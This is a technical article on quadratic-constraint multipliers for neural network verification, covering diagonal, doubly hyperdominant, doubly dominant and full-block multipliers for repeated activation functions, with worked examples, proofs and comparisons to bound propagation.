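# Multipliers for repeated activation functions in neural network verification

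## Quadratic constraints, multipliers and what a shared activation adds

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. A typical claim is that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the label a classifier gives an image. Testing cannot settle such a claim, because the set contains infinitely many images. Exact methods based on integer programming or logic solvers can settle it for small networks, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with network size. Many verifiers therefore compute an outer estimate, which is a set containing every output the network can produce from the given inputs, and check the claim against it.

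One family of these verifiers comes from robust control, the part of control engineering that deals with imperfectly known systems. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces the network's nonlinear activation functions with quadratic inequalities between their inputs and outputs. A solver then looks for weights such that the weighted sum of the inequalities proves the desired property. The matrix of weights is called the multiplier. It is usually diagonal, with one weight per neuron and no interaction between neurons, so it cannot express the fact that all the neurons in a layer apply the same function.

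### A layer and its sector inequality

A layer takes an input x and computes the pre-activation v = Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector. It then applies the same scalar activation function φ to each of the n entries of v to get the output w, where w_i = φ(v_i). The map from v to w is called a repeated nonlinearity because every entry uses the same φ. Two common choices of φ are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, v_i), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(v_i).

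Both are slope-restricted on [0,1]. For any two different inputs a and b,

0 ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ 1,

so the function never falls and never rises faster than its input. If φ(0) = 0 as well, setting b = 0 shows that φ(a) always lies between 0 and a. That is the sector inequality:

w_i (v_i − w_i) ≥ 0.

Slope restriction on [0,1] implies the sector inequality only if the function is zero at the origin. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is slope-restricted on [0,1], but it equals 1/2 at v = 0, where the product in the sector inequality is −1/4. For such a function, one has to subtract the offset before using the inequality.

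Now give each neuron a weight T_ii ≥ 0, add up the n inequalities and double the result. With T the diagonal matrix of these weights, the sum is

[v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] ≥ 0, where M = [0, T; T, −2T]

and a semicolon starts a new row of blocks. This M is the diagonal multiplier. More generally, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, define a quadratic constraint (QC) as any inequality [v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] ≥ 0 that holds for every v and the corresponding w, whatever the structure of the symmetric matrix M. The diagonal form is only the simplest way to get one.

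### From weighted inequalities to a proof

The sector inequality contains no information about the trained weights. They come in through v. Take a network with one hidden layer, v = W⁰x + b⁰ and f(x) = W¹w + b¹, and collect the input, the activations and a constant in one vector z = (x, w, 1). Fazlyab and colleagues write three things as quadratic forms in z:

- The input set. If each x_i lies between limits l_i and u_i, every product (x_i − l_i)(u_i − x_i) is non-negative. A weighted sum of the products has the form zᵀ M_in(P) z ≥ 0, where P holds the weights.
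- The activation layer. Substituting W⁰x + b⁰ for v turns its quadratic constraint into zᵀ M_mid(Q) z ≥ 0. Here Q is the multiplier, with an extra row and column for the constant.
- The claim to prove, zᵀ M_out(S) z ≤ 0. For example, S can encode that a weighted sum of the outputs stays below a number d.

The certificate is the condition

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the quadratic form of the matrix is never positive. To see why this suffices, multiply by zᵀ on the left and z on the right. The three terms add up to at most zero. The input set and the activation layer contribute non-negative amounts, so the term for the claim must be at most zero.

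The condition is linear in P, Q and the limit d, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Finding the P and Q that minimise d is therefore a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem with reliable solvers. For a deep network, v contains the pre-activations of all layers and w contains their outputs, and the same argument applies.

The smallest possible case shows what the multiplier does. Let the network be a single neuron, f(x) = φ(x), and let the claim be f(x)² ≤ ρx² for all x. With weight t on the sector inequality, the LMI is

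[−ρ, t; t, 1 − 2t] ⪯ 0,

which holds when t > 1/2 and ρ ≥ t²/(2t − 1). The weight t = 2 proves the claim with ρ = 4/3. The weight t = 1 proves it with ρ = 1, and for ReLU no smaller ρ is true, because φ(1) = 1. Every admissible weight gives a true bound, and the solver looks for the weight that gives the best one.

A class of multipliers is sound when the real activation layer satisfies the inequality of every member. Certificates built on a sound class are true, but they can be loose, and failing to find one proves nothing about the network. There are two reasons for the looseness. First, the constraints usually admit functions other than the actual φ, so the proof has to cover those too. Second, adding up weighted inequalities, which control engineers call the S-procedure, is in general only a sufficient test of whether the inequalities imply the claim.

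Enlarging a sound class of multipliers never worsens the best bound, because every multiplier in the smaller class is still available. Each additional constraint can remove functions from the set that satisfies all the constraints, but cannot add any. Whether the bound improves depends on whether the removed functions were the ones that limited it.

### Two neurons with the same activation

Let φ be any function with slope in [0,1] and φ(0) = 0, and let two neurons with this activation have inputs v = (2, 1) and outputs w = (w₁, w₂). The sector inequalities restrict w₁ to [0, 2] and w₂ to [0, 1] independently, so they allow w₁ − w₂ to take any value in [−1, 2].

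Both extremes are impossible for a shared φ. The value −1 needs φ(2) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, a function that falls. The value 2 needs φ(2) = 2 and φ(1) = 0, a function that rises by 2 while its input rises by 1. The slope restriction, which compares any two points on the graph of φ, applies just as well when the two points belong to two neurons. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it as

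(w₂ − w₁)(v₂ − v₁ − (w₂ − w₁)) ≥ 0.

For v = (2, 1) this leaves w₁ − w₂ in [0, 1], an interval a third as long. The difference is 1 for ReLU and about 0.20 for tanh. The constraints on (w₁, w₂) can't be tightened further at this v without knowing more about φ, because any pair that satisfies the two sector inequalities and the pair inequality comes from an admissible function, the one with slope w₂ between 0 and 1 and slope w₁ − w₂ between 1 and 2.

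No diagonal weights can recover this. At w = (0, 1) and at w = (2, 0) both sector products are zero, so the weighted sum is zero for every diagonal T and the constraint holds. The pair inequality has the same matrix form M = [0, T; T, −2T], but with T = [1, −1; −1, 1]. The quadratic form then equals −4 at both points, which rules them out. Coupling two neurons therefore means giving T off-diagonal entries, and the valid combinations form the class of doubly hyperdominant matrices.

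This effect also tightens certified bounds. The network f(x) = φ(2x) − φ(x) has the pre-activation v = (2, 1) above at x = 1. The diagonal weights T₁₁ = 1 and T₂₂ = 2 give the bound |f(x)| ≤ 2|x|. No diagonal multiplier gives a smaller bound, because the point w = (2, 0) satisfies both sector inequalities at x = 1. The pair inequality alone gives a tighter one. With δ = w₁ − w₂, it becomes δ(x − δ) ≥ 0, which is the sector inequality of the single neuron treated earlier, so the same calculation gives |f(x)| ≤ |x|, which is exact for ReLU.

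The improvement depends on the minus sign. For φ(2x) + φ(x), the sector inequalities already limit the output at x = 1 to 3, which ReLU reaches, so the pair inequality adds nothing. Outgoing weights in real layers have mixed signs, so the improvement there probably lies between these two cases, and experiments are needed to measure it. Fazlyab and colleagues expect the pair inequalities to help most in deep networks. If every layer uses the same φ, neurons in different layers can also form pairs.

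### Output bounds, Lipschitz bounds and feedback loops

In *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas derive the three kinds of certificate that recur in this field from one template by changing the matrix that encodes the claim.

An output bound applies to each input in a set individually. In image classification, the set might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from those of a given picture, and the claim is that the correct class keeps the highest score. Each rival class needs its own LMI, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine for each picture.

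A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̃‖ for all inputs x and x̃, so it limits how sensitive the network is to any perturbation. If the current output is a distance d from the nearest change of label, no perturbation smaller than d/L can change the label. Proving a Lipschitz bound requires incremental quadratic constraints, which apply to the differences between two pre-activations and between the two corresponding outputs. A non-negative diagonal T works here without change because the slope restriction compares φ at any two inputs of the same neuron. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed by counterexample that coupled multipliers do not carry over to incremental constraints.

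The remaining kind of certificate concerns behaviour over time. A network may act as the controller of a machine, or it may be recurrent and feed its own state back to itself. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, treat a recurrent network as a linear system connected in a loop with an activation layer:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ w(k) + B₂ d(k).

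Here x(k) is the state at time k and d(k) is an outside disturbance. The pre-activation v(k) and an output e(k) are also linear in these signals. The loop is internally stable if x(k) tends to zero from every starting state when d is zero. Its induced ℓ₂ gain is below γ if, starting from x(0) = 0, the sum of ‖e(k)‖² over time stays below γ² times the sum of ‖d(k)‖² for every nonzero disturbance for which the latter sum is finite.

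The LMI for this case has one more unknown, a matrix P ⪰ 0 that defines a stored energy V(x) = xᵀPx. It implies, at every time step,

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + ‖e(k)‖² + [v(k); w(k)]ᵀ M [v(k); w(k)] ≤ γ²‖d(k)‖².

Summing these inequalities over time cancels every energy except the first, which is zero, and the last, which is non-negative. The multiplier terms are also non-negative because the constraint is valid. Dropping the last energy and the multiplier terms leaves the gain bound. Since the LMI is strict, each step also has a small surplus, which forces the state to zero when d = 0.

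### Validity, gain and cost

Replacing a diagonal multiplier with one that couples neurons raises three questions: whether the coupling is valid for the given certificate, how much it tightens the bound, and how much computation the larger optimisation problem requires.

Validity comes first because a false inequality can "prove" a bound that is too small, and a solver minimising the bound over a class that contains invalid multipliers tends to select them. The pair inequality compares two neurons at one input, which may give little information about sensitivity, as the example above shows. With φ(v) = max(0, v − 1.5), the network f(x) = φ(2x) − φ(x) still satisfies |f(x)| ≤ |x|, but its slope near x = 1 is 2.

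A diagonal T has n unknowns, and a separate weight for every pair of neurons adds n(n − 1)/2 more. For 1,000 neurons, that is 499,500 additional unknowns. Even diagonal multipliers lead to large problems, because the matrix in the LMI grows with the total number of neurons. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) start from one diagonal multiplier per layer and still find the full SDP too large for deep and wide networks. They replace it with smaller conditions that use separately computed Lipschitz estimates.

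The competing approach, bound propagation, encloses each activation function between two straight lines and passes the resulting bounds through the network layer by layer. It handles far larger models than SDP verifiers, whose practical limit *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts at about 10,000 neurons. The paper also shows how treating neurons separately can weaken verification. On an image classifier with about 65,000 neurons, and perturbations limited in Euclidean length, three leading bound-propagation verifiers certified between 2.5% and 6% of the test images, while a hybrid that adds one coupling parameter per layer certified 63.5%. However, the coupling in that experiment comes from the round shape of the input set and would exist even if every neuron had a different activation function, so the result does not measure how much a shared activation contributes.

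## Doubly hyperdominant multipliers: coupling every pair of neurons

Let s = v − w be the part of the pre-activation that the activation function removes. For ReLU, s_i = min(0, v_i). If φ has slope in [0,1], neither φ(v) nor v − φ(v) ever falls as v rises. So when two neurons share φ, the one with the larger pre-activation has at least as large a w and at least as large an s. This gives the pair inequality of the previous section in a shorter form:

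(w_i − w_j)(s_i − s_j) ≥ 0.

If φ(0) = 0, an imaginary neuron whose pre-activation is zero has w = 0 and s = 0. Applying the same comparison to neuron i and this imaginary neuron gives the sector inequality, w_i s_i ≥ 0.

### From pairs to a matrix

Give each pair of neurons a weight λ_ij ≥ 0 and each single neuron a weight λ_i ≥ 0, and add everything up:

Σ_i λ_i w_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} λ_ij (w_i − w_j)(s_i − s_j) ≥ 0.

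Multiplying out one pair term gives w_i s_i + w_j s_j − w_i s_j − w_j s_i. The sum is therefore wᵀQs, or wᵀQ(v − w), where Q is a symmetric matrix with entries

- Q_ij = −λ_ij off the diagonal,
- Q_ii = λ_i + Σ_{j≠i} λ_ij on the diagonal.

The pair weights cancel in each row sum, so row i of Q sums to λ_i, and by symmetry so does column i. Q therefore has non-positive off-diagonal entries and non-negative row and column sums, so it is doubly hyperdominant by definition. Willems and Brockett (1968), in *Some New Rearrangement Inequalities Having Application in Stability Analysis*, took "hyperdominant" from electrical network theory and added "doubly" because the condition applies to columns as well as rows.

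Any symmetric doubly hyperdominant Q also determines the weights, with λ_ij = −Q_ij for i ≠ j and λ_i equal to the sum of row i. For example, Q = [3, −2; −2, 2] gives weight 2 to the pair, weight 1 to the first neuron and weight 0 to the second. Symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrices therefore correspond exactly to the weighted sums of pair and sector inequalities, and the diagonal multiplier is the case where every λ_ij is zero.

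If every row sums to zero, only pair terms remain, and the inequality holds even when φ(0) ≠ 0. The general lemma of Fazlyab and colleagues for repeated nonlinearities has this form, so it covers the sigmoid directly. Using single-neuron terms for the sigmoid as well requires giving the imaginary neuron its correct values, w = 1/2 and s = −1/2. The comparison then becomes (w_i − 1/2)(s_i + 1/2) ≥ 0. The constant entry of the vector z lets the LMI include the linear and constant terms of this inequality.

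The notation section of *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, misprints the sign of the off-diagonal entries. It gives them as non-negative, but the matrix derived later in the paper has them non-positive. The matrix Q = [0, 1; 1, 0] satisfies the misprinted definition, but for ReLU at v = (1, −1) we have w = (1, 0) and s = (0, −1), so wᵀQs = −1. A program that copied the definition would therefore include false inequalities in its search.

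### Non-symmetric matrices and the rearrangement inequality

Nothing in the LMI requires Q to be symmetric. For any square Q, the multiplier

M = [0, Qᵀ; Q, −(Q + Qᵀ)]

gives [v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] = 2wᵀQ(v − w). Adding up pair inequalities only ever produces a symmetric Q, but wᵀQs ≥ 0 holds for every doubly hyperdominant matrix, including those with Q_ij ≠ Q_ji. That needs a different proof, which Willems and Brockett supplied while studying the stability of feedback loops. Vahedi Noori and colleagues take the result from a later account, Willems's book *The Analysis of Feedback Systems* (1971).

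The proof uses two properties of the numbers s_i and w_i. The pair inequalities imply that they are similarly ordered, meaning that s_i < s_j implies w_i ≤ w_j, so some renumbering of the neurons puts both lists in nondecreasing order. The sector inequalities imply that they are unbiased, meaning that s_i w_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Begin with a nonzero Q whose rows and columns all sum to exactly zero. Choose a number r at least as large as every entry of Q, and define R = I − Q/r. The off-diagonal entries of R are −Q_ij/r, which are non-negative, and the diagonal entries 1 − Q_ii/r are non-negative by the choice of r. Every row and column of R sums to 1, so R is what mathematicians call a doubly stochastic matrix. By a theorem of Birkhoff, each such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, R = Σ_k c_k P_k, where the weights c_k are non-negative and sum to 1. Therefore

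Q = r(I − R) = r Σ_k c_k (I − P_k).

It remains to prove the inequality for a single matrix I − P. If P sends position i to position π(i), then

wᵀ(I − P)s = Σ_i w_i s_i − Σ_i w_i s_π(i).

The first sum multiplies each w_i by its own s_i, while the second pairs the same numbers in a different order. The rearrangement inequality of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya states that, for similarly ordered lists, no other pairing gives a larger sum than the first. They compared it to hanging weights on a lever with hooks at various distances from the pivot. The turning force is greatest when the heaviest weight is on the farthest hook, the next heaviest on the next farthest, and so on.

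An exchange argument proves it. Suppose some pairing matches the smaller of two w values, w_i, with the larger of two s values, s_k, and the larger w value, w_j, with the smaller s value, s_l. Swapping the partners changes the sum by (w_j − w_i)(s_k − s_l), which is not negative. Repeating such swaps leads to the pairing with both lists in rising order, without ever decreasing the sum.

When the row and column sums are positive, we add the imaginary neuron as number n + 1, with w = s = 0, and extend Q by one row and one column. Each entry of the new column is minus the sum of its row, each entry of the new row is minus the sum of its column, and the corner entry is the sum of all entries of Q. The extended matrix has zero row and column sums and non-positive off-diagonal entries. The extended lists are still similarly ordered, because the condition for neuron i and the new one is s_i w_i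 ≥ 0, which already holds. The earlier argument therefore applies to the extended matrix. The new neuron adds nothing to the sum, so wᵀQs ≥ 0 for the original Q.

The permutations appear only in the proof. The solver chooses the n² entries of Q subject to n² + n linear inequalities, of which n(n − 1) constrain the signs and 2n constrain the sums. For large n, a symmetric Q has roughly half as many unknowns.

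### A cycle of three neurons

The smallest permutation that is not its own inverse is a cycle through three positions, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. It gives

I − P = [1, −1, 0; 0, 1, −1; −1, 0, 1],

and the inequality

w₁(s₁ − s₂) + w₂(s₂ − s₃) + w₃(s₃ − s₁) ≥ 0.

If φ(0) = 0, φ(3) = 1 and φ(6) = 3, with straight lines between these points, then v = (6, 3, 0) gives w = (3, 1, 0) and s = (3, 2, 0). The matched sum is 9 + 2 + 0 = 11 and the cyclic pairing gives 6 + 0 + 0 = 6, so the left side of the inequality is 11 − 6 = 5. Running the cycle in the other direction gives 11 − 3 = 8. The three pair products are 2, 9 and 2, which add up to 13, the same as 5 + 8.

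That agreement holds for any w and s because the two cyclic expressions add up to the sum of the three pair products, equally weighted. A symmetric multiplier must weight the two directions equally, but a non-symmetric one can use just one of them. This is possible even with two neurons. If the third neuron in the cycle is the imaginary one, the inequality becomes w₁(s₁ − s₂) + w₂s₂ ≥ 0, with the non-symmetric matrix Q = [1, −1; 0, 1].

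The extra freedom helps even though it excludes no additional points. As with the two neurons of the previous section, any points that satisfy every pair and sector inequality lie on the graph of an admissible function, which joins them and the origin by straight lines. The cyclic inequality holds for every such function, so it follows from the pair and sector inequalities. But deriving it depends on sorting the neurons first, and the LMI can only add up inequalities with fixed weights. This is the second source of looseness described in the previous section.

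An artificial claim about three neurons puts a number on the difference. With P the cyclic permutation, look for the smallest κ such that

wᵀPs − wᵀs ≤ κ(‖w‖² + ‖s‖²)

for every v. The rearrangement inequality shows that κ = 0 is true. A proof by multiplier has to establish wᵀ(P − I + Q)s ≤ κ(‖w‖² + ‖s‖²) for all vectors w and s, whether or not an activation function links them. This holds exactly when P − I + Q stretches no vector by a factor of more than 2κ. The results for the three kinds of multiplier are:

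| Allowed Q | Best choice | Smallest provable κ |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | I | 0.5 |
| Symmetric, doubly hyperdominant | I − (P + Pᵀ)/2 | √3/4 ≈ 0.433 |
| Any doubly hyperdominant | I − P | 0 |

In this example, almost all of the improvement comes from the non-symmetric couplings. But the claim being verified is a cyclic inequality, so the example shows that a gap exists and gives little evidence of how large it would be in a trained network.

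### The conditions cannot be weaker

No larger set of matrices Q is valid for the whole class of functions with slope in [0,1] and φ(0) = 0, and three simple functions are enough to prove it. Let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and let u be the vector of ones. Each row of the table below gives a pre-activation, the resulting w and s, and the condition that wᵀQs ≥ 0 imposes on Q.

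| φ(v) | Pre-activation v | w | s | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, v) | e_i − e_j, with i ≠ j | e_i | −e_j | Q_ij ≤ 0 |
| max(0, v − 1) | u + e_i | e_i | u | Row i has a non-negative sum |
| min(v, 1) | u + e_j | u | e_j | Column j has a non-negative sum |

In the second row, for instance, neuron i has pre-activation 2 and output 1, while every other neuron has pre-activation 1 and output 0. Every entry of s is then 1, so wᵀQs is the sum of row i of Q.

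A matrix that is valid for these three functions is therefore doubly hyperdominant and, by the rearrangement argument, also valid for every other function in the class. Willems and Brockett proved the corresponding statement for similarly ordered, unbiased lists, using similar test lists.

The converse covers only inequalities of the form wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0 that hold for every function in the class, so a particular activation function may satisfy the inequality for more matrices Q. A general multiplier M also has an upper-left block, which this form sets to zero, and the three test functions give no reason to think that zero is always the best choice.

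Control engineers wanted a sharp description of this kind well before the question arose for neural networks. Repeated nonlinearities occur, for example, in anti-windup schemes, which keep a controller well behaved when its actuators reach their limits. D'Amato and colleagues (2001), in *New results for analysis of systems with repeated nonlinearities*, derived quadratic constraints for diagonal operators whose entries are all the same monotone or slope-restricted function. Kulkarni and Safonov (2002), in *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, derived the largest class of bounded linear time-invariant operators that preserve the positivity of a repeated monotone nonlinearity. In their setting v and w are signals, and the operator may combine values from different times; a constant matrix Q is the memoryless case. Turner, Kerr and Sofrony (2012), in *On stability analysis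 for systems containing repeated scalar slope-restricted nonlinearities*, built LMI stability tests on such a characterisation and found little conservatism in several examples.

Kulkarni and Safonov treat monotone functions, which have no upper limit on their slope and satisfy the static inequality wᵀQv ≥ 0. Vahedi Noori and colleagues note that a transformation of the data extends the result to slopes in [0,1]. This is the transformation used above, which replaces the input v with s = v − w. The resulting inequality, wᵀQv ≥ wᵀQw, is stronger than the monotone one because the symmetric part of a doubly hyperdominant matrix is positive semidefinite, so wᵀQw ≥ 0.

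### A direct proof for ReLU

ReLU belongs to the class, so every doubly hyperdominant multiplier is sound for its values. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, also by Vahedi Noori and colleagues, contains a separate proof that needs neither permutations nor Birkhoff's theorem. It splits the neurons into active ones, with v_i ≥ 0, and inactive ones, with v_i < 0. An active neuron has s_i = 0 and an inactive neuron has w_i = 0, so most terms of wᵀQs vanish and the rest are

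wᵀQs = Σ w_i Q_ij s_j, with i active and j inactive.

In each term, w_i ≥ 0, Q_ij ≤ 0 and s_j < 0, so the product is non-negative. For v = (2, −3, 1), the expression is −6Q₁₂ − 3Q₃₂.

The diagonal of Q never appears, and the proof uses only the signs of the off-diagonal entries, so for ReLU alone one can drop the conditions on the row and column sums. The sign conditions are still necessary, because ReLU is the test function that forces Q_ij ≤ 0 in the table.

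### Odd activation functions

The hyperbolic tangent is odd: tanh(−v) = −tanh(v). If (v_j, w_j) lies on the graph of an odd function, so does (−v_j, −w_j), and comparing neuron i with this mirror image of neuron j gives a second pair inequality:

(w_i + w_j)(s_i + s_j) ≥ 0.

Its matrix has positive off-diagonal entries. Combining both kinds of pair inequality with the sector inequalities produces matrices called doubly dominant. Their off-diagonal entries may have either sign, but each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and at least the corresponding sum for its column. Every doubly hyperdominant matrix is also doubly dominant, because the two conditions coincide when the off-diagonal entries are non-positive.

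Willems and Brockett extended the result to non-symmetric doubly dominant matrices by reducing it to the previous case. Since w_i and s_i have the same sign,

wᵀQs ≥ Σ_i Q_ii |w_i||s_i| − Σ_{i≠j} |Q_ij||w_i||s_j|.

The right side is the quadratic expression of a doubly hyperdominant matrix, applied to the absolute values |w_i| and |s_i|. For an odd φ, these equal φ(|v_i|) and |v_i| − φ(|v_i|), so they are similarly ordered and the right side is non-negative. Here too, the condition is necessary for the class as a whole, as two odd functions show. The dead zone, which is zero up to |v| = 1 and has slope 1 beyond, makes dominance along the rows necessary. The saturation, which has slope 1 up to |v| = 1 and is constant beyond, makes dominance along the columns necessary.

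Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, explains the role of oddness through convexity. The integral F(a) = ∫₀ᵃ φ(x) dx of a monotone function is convex, so for any two numbers a and b,

(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F(a) − F(b).

Summing this inequality around a cycle of inputs cancels every F term, which gives another proof of the rearrangement inequality for a monotone function. If φ is odd, then F is even, so replacing b with −b changes the left side to (a + b)φ(a) and leaves the right side unchanged. Turner takes a and b to be values of one signal at two different times, which is the original setting of Zames–Falb multipliers.

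A small network shows how much an odd activation function can tighten a bound. Let f(x) = φ(2x) + φ(−x), so that v = (2x, −x). For ReLU, f(1) = 2, so no multiplier valid for all functions with slope in [0,1] can prove a bound tighter than |f(x)| ≤ 2|x|. If φ is odd, the second pair inequality applies. With δ = w₁ + w₂ = f(x), it becomes δ(x − δ) ≥ 0, which gives |f(x)| ≤ |x|. For tanh, the constant 1 in this bound is the best possible, because f(x)/x tends to 1 as x tends to zero.

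With ReLU, the same multiplier would give the bound |f(x)| ≤ |x|, which is false at x = 1. Its matrix is Q = [1, 1; 1, 1]. At v = (1, −1), ReLU gives w = (1, 0) and s = v − w = (0, −1), so wᵀQ(v − w) = −1. A doubly dominant multiplier with any positive off-diagonal entry is therefore unsound for ReLU. The larger class does apply to the sigmoid's outputs once its offset is subtracted, because 1/(1 + e^(−v)) − 1/2 = tanh(v/2)/2 is odd.

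### Other slope limits

Many activation functions have slopes between limits other than 0 and 1. The leaky ReLU, for instance, multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number a instead of setting them to zero, so its slope lies in [a, 1]. Suppose φ(0) = 0 and the slope of φ lies in [α, β] with α < β. Then w − αv and βv − w both have entries that never fall as the corresponding v_i rises, and they take over the roles of w and s:

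(w − αv)ᵀ Q (βv − w) ≥ 0 for every doubly hyperdominant Q.

Multiplying out and doubling gives the multiplier

M = [−αβ(Q + Qᵀ), βQᵀ + αQ; βQ + αQᵀ, −(Q + Qᵀ)].

Setting α = 0 and β = 1 gives the earlier form. When Q is symmetric, the multiplier is the matrix of Fazlyab and colleagues, with blocks −2αβQ, (α + β)Q and −2Q. If φ is odd, Q is allowed to be doubly dominant.

Any function with slope in [α, β] can be written as αv + (β − α)ψ(v), where ψ has slope in [0,1]. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that an invertible transformation of this kind maps the valid constraints of one function exactly onto those of the other, so the change of variables loses no constraints. The converse therefore also holds for the class with slopes in [α, β], meaning that no larger set of matrices Q is valid in this form.

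Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) state the same lemma for slope limits α ≤ 0 ≤ β in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) repeats it but calls the multipliers O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers, to credit O'Shea's part in developing them. Both papers require the largest slope to be strictly below β, yet apply the lemma to ReLU with β = 1, although ReLU's slope reaches 1. The lemma still holds in this case because the argument above allows the slope to equal β. The argument also allows a positive α, which is needed for leaky ReLU.

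Correct slope limits tighten the constraint. For the two neurons with v = (2, 1) in the previous section, the limits of a leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 narrow the range of w₁ − w₂ from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. Bounds on the pre-activations can also help. If every v_i lies in [−1, 1], the slope of tanh stays above 0.41, so α = 0.41 is valid there although the global limit is 0. With a single matrix Q, however, all the coupled neurons must use the same α and β. One neuron whose pre-activation can reach 3, where the slope of tanh is about 0.01, lowers the usable α for the whole group. A diagonal multiplier lets each neuron keep its own limits.

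## Full-block multipliers and coupling without a shared activation

A doubly hyperdominant Q can couple two neurons only if they share an activation function and its slope limits. Full-block multipliers also have off-diagonal entries, but they rely only on the sector inequality of each neuron, so each neuron can have its own function and limits.

### Activations as unknown gains

The sector inequality puts w_i between 0 and v_i, so w_i = δ_i v_i for some number δ_i in [0,1] that depends on v_i. For the whole layer, w = Δv, where Δ is the diagonal matrix with entries δ_i. Split M into four n × n blocks, M = [X, Y; Yᵀ, Z]. Then

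[v; w]ᵀ M [v; w] = vᵀ(X + YΔ + ΔYᵀ + ΔZΔ)v.

The quadratic constraint is valid if the matrix in brackets, [I; Δ]ᵀ M [I; Δ], is positive semidefinite for every diagonal Δ with entries in [0,1]. The matrices M with this property form the full-block class. Control engineers first used these multipliers for systems whose parameters vary within known limits. They call the corresponding stability test for sector-bounded functions the full-block circle criterion.

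*An Exact, Finite Dimensional Representation for Full-Block, Circle Criterion Multipliers* (Biertümpfel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the class of full-block multipliers is complete for layers whose neurons may have different sector-bounded functions. If the quadratic form is negative for some Δ and v, the linear functions φ_i(x) = δ_i x violate the constraint. These functions also have slopes in [0,1], so restricting slopes to that range adds no further constraints as long as the functions may differ.

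Sharing a function adds no valid multipliers if only the function's sector is known. Suppose M gives a negative value at some v and w = Δv. We can change v slightly so that its entries are distinct and nonzero and the value is still negative. Joining the origin and the points (v_i, w_i) with straight lines then gives a single function in the sector that violates the constraint. This function may decrease, so the pair inequality requires the slope restriction as well as the shared φ.

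### The vertex test

The definition of the class imposes infinitely many conditions, one for each Δ. To reduce them to a finite number, fix v and vary a single entry δ_i. The quadratic form is then a quadratic function of δ_i with leading coefficient Z_ii v_i². If Z_ii ≤ 0, this function is concave, so its smallest value on [0,1] lies at 0 or 1. Moving the entries to an endpoint one after another never has to increase the value, and it ends at a corner, where every δ_i is 0 or 1. If all Z_ii ≤ 0, it is therefore enough to check

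X + YC + CYᵀ + CZC ⪰ 0

for the 2ⁿ diagonal matrices C with entries 0 and 1. Each check is an LMI in the unknown M. Ten neurons need 1,024 of them and thirty need more than a billion.

The sign condition is necessary for this argument. For one neuron, the expression v² − 5vw + 5w² equals v² at both corners, w = 0 and w = v, but −v²/4 at w = v/2.

The vertex test excludes valid multipliers with a positive Z_ii. For a single neuron this makes no difference, because every valid form is a multiple of the sector expression plus a form that is never negative, such as (v − 2w)², and adding such a form to M only makes the LMI harder to satisfy. For several neurons the exclusion can matter, but only if v depends directly on w. In a network with one hidden layer, v depends on x alone, so the part of the LMI that is quadratic in w consists of Z and a contribution from the claim. That contribution is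 zero for a bound on a weighted sum of outputs and positive semidefinite for a bound on their size. The LMI therefore requires Z ⪯ 0, and the test excludes no valid multiplier that could satisfy it. The same holds for a feedback loop in which v(k) does not depend on w(k). In deep networks v does depend on w, because the outputs of one layer enter the pre-activations of the next.

A sequence of finer tests closes the gap in the limit. Fetzer's thesis *From classical absolute stability tests towards a comprehensive robustness analysis* (2017), which includes the results of Fetzer and Scherer's article *Full-block multipliers for repeated, slope-restricted scalar nonlinearities* (2017), bases these tests on a theorem of Pólya. Every Δ is a weighted average of the corners, Δ = Σ_l λ_l C_l, with non-negative weights λ_l that sum to 1. Written in terms of these weights, [I; Δ]ᵀ M [I; Δ] is a polynomial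 with matrix coefficients, and it is positive if every coefficient is positive. Multiplying it by (Σ_l λ_l)^d, which equals 1, changes the coefficients but not the value. A larger d never excludes a multiplier that a smaller d admits, and every M that strictly satisfies the original conditions passes the test at some finite d. With three neurons, there are 36 coefficients to check at d = 0 and 120 at d = 1.

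Fetzer also proves that the benefit depends entirely on coupling. If X, Y and Z are all diagonal, the ordinary diagonal multiplier can certify everything that the vertex test with Z ≺ 0 can.

### Two neurons with different functions

Consider the inequality

(v₁ − v₂)² + 2w₁w₂ ≥ 0.

Its blocks are X = [1, −1; −1, 1], Y = 0 and Z = [0, 1; 1, 0], so both diagonal entries of Z are zero and the vertex test applies:

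| δ₁, δ₂ | Left side |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (v₁ − v₂)² |
| 1, 0 | (v₁ − v₂)² |
| 0, 1 | (v₁ − v₂)² |
| 1, 1 | v₁² + v₂² |

All four are non-negative, so the inequality holds for any two functions in the sector, such as ReLU for one neuron and tanh for the other. The coefficient 2 can rise to 4, where the value at the last corner becomes (v₁ + v₂)².

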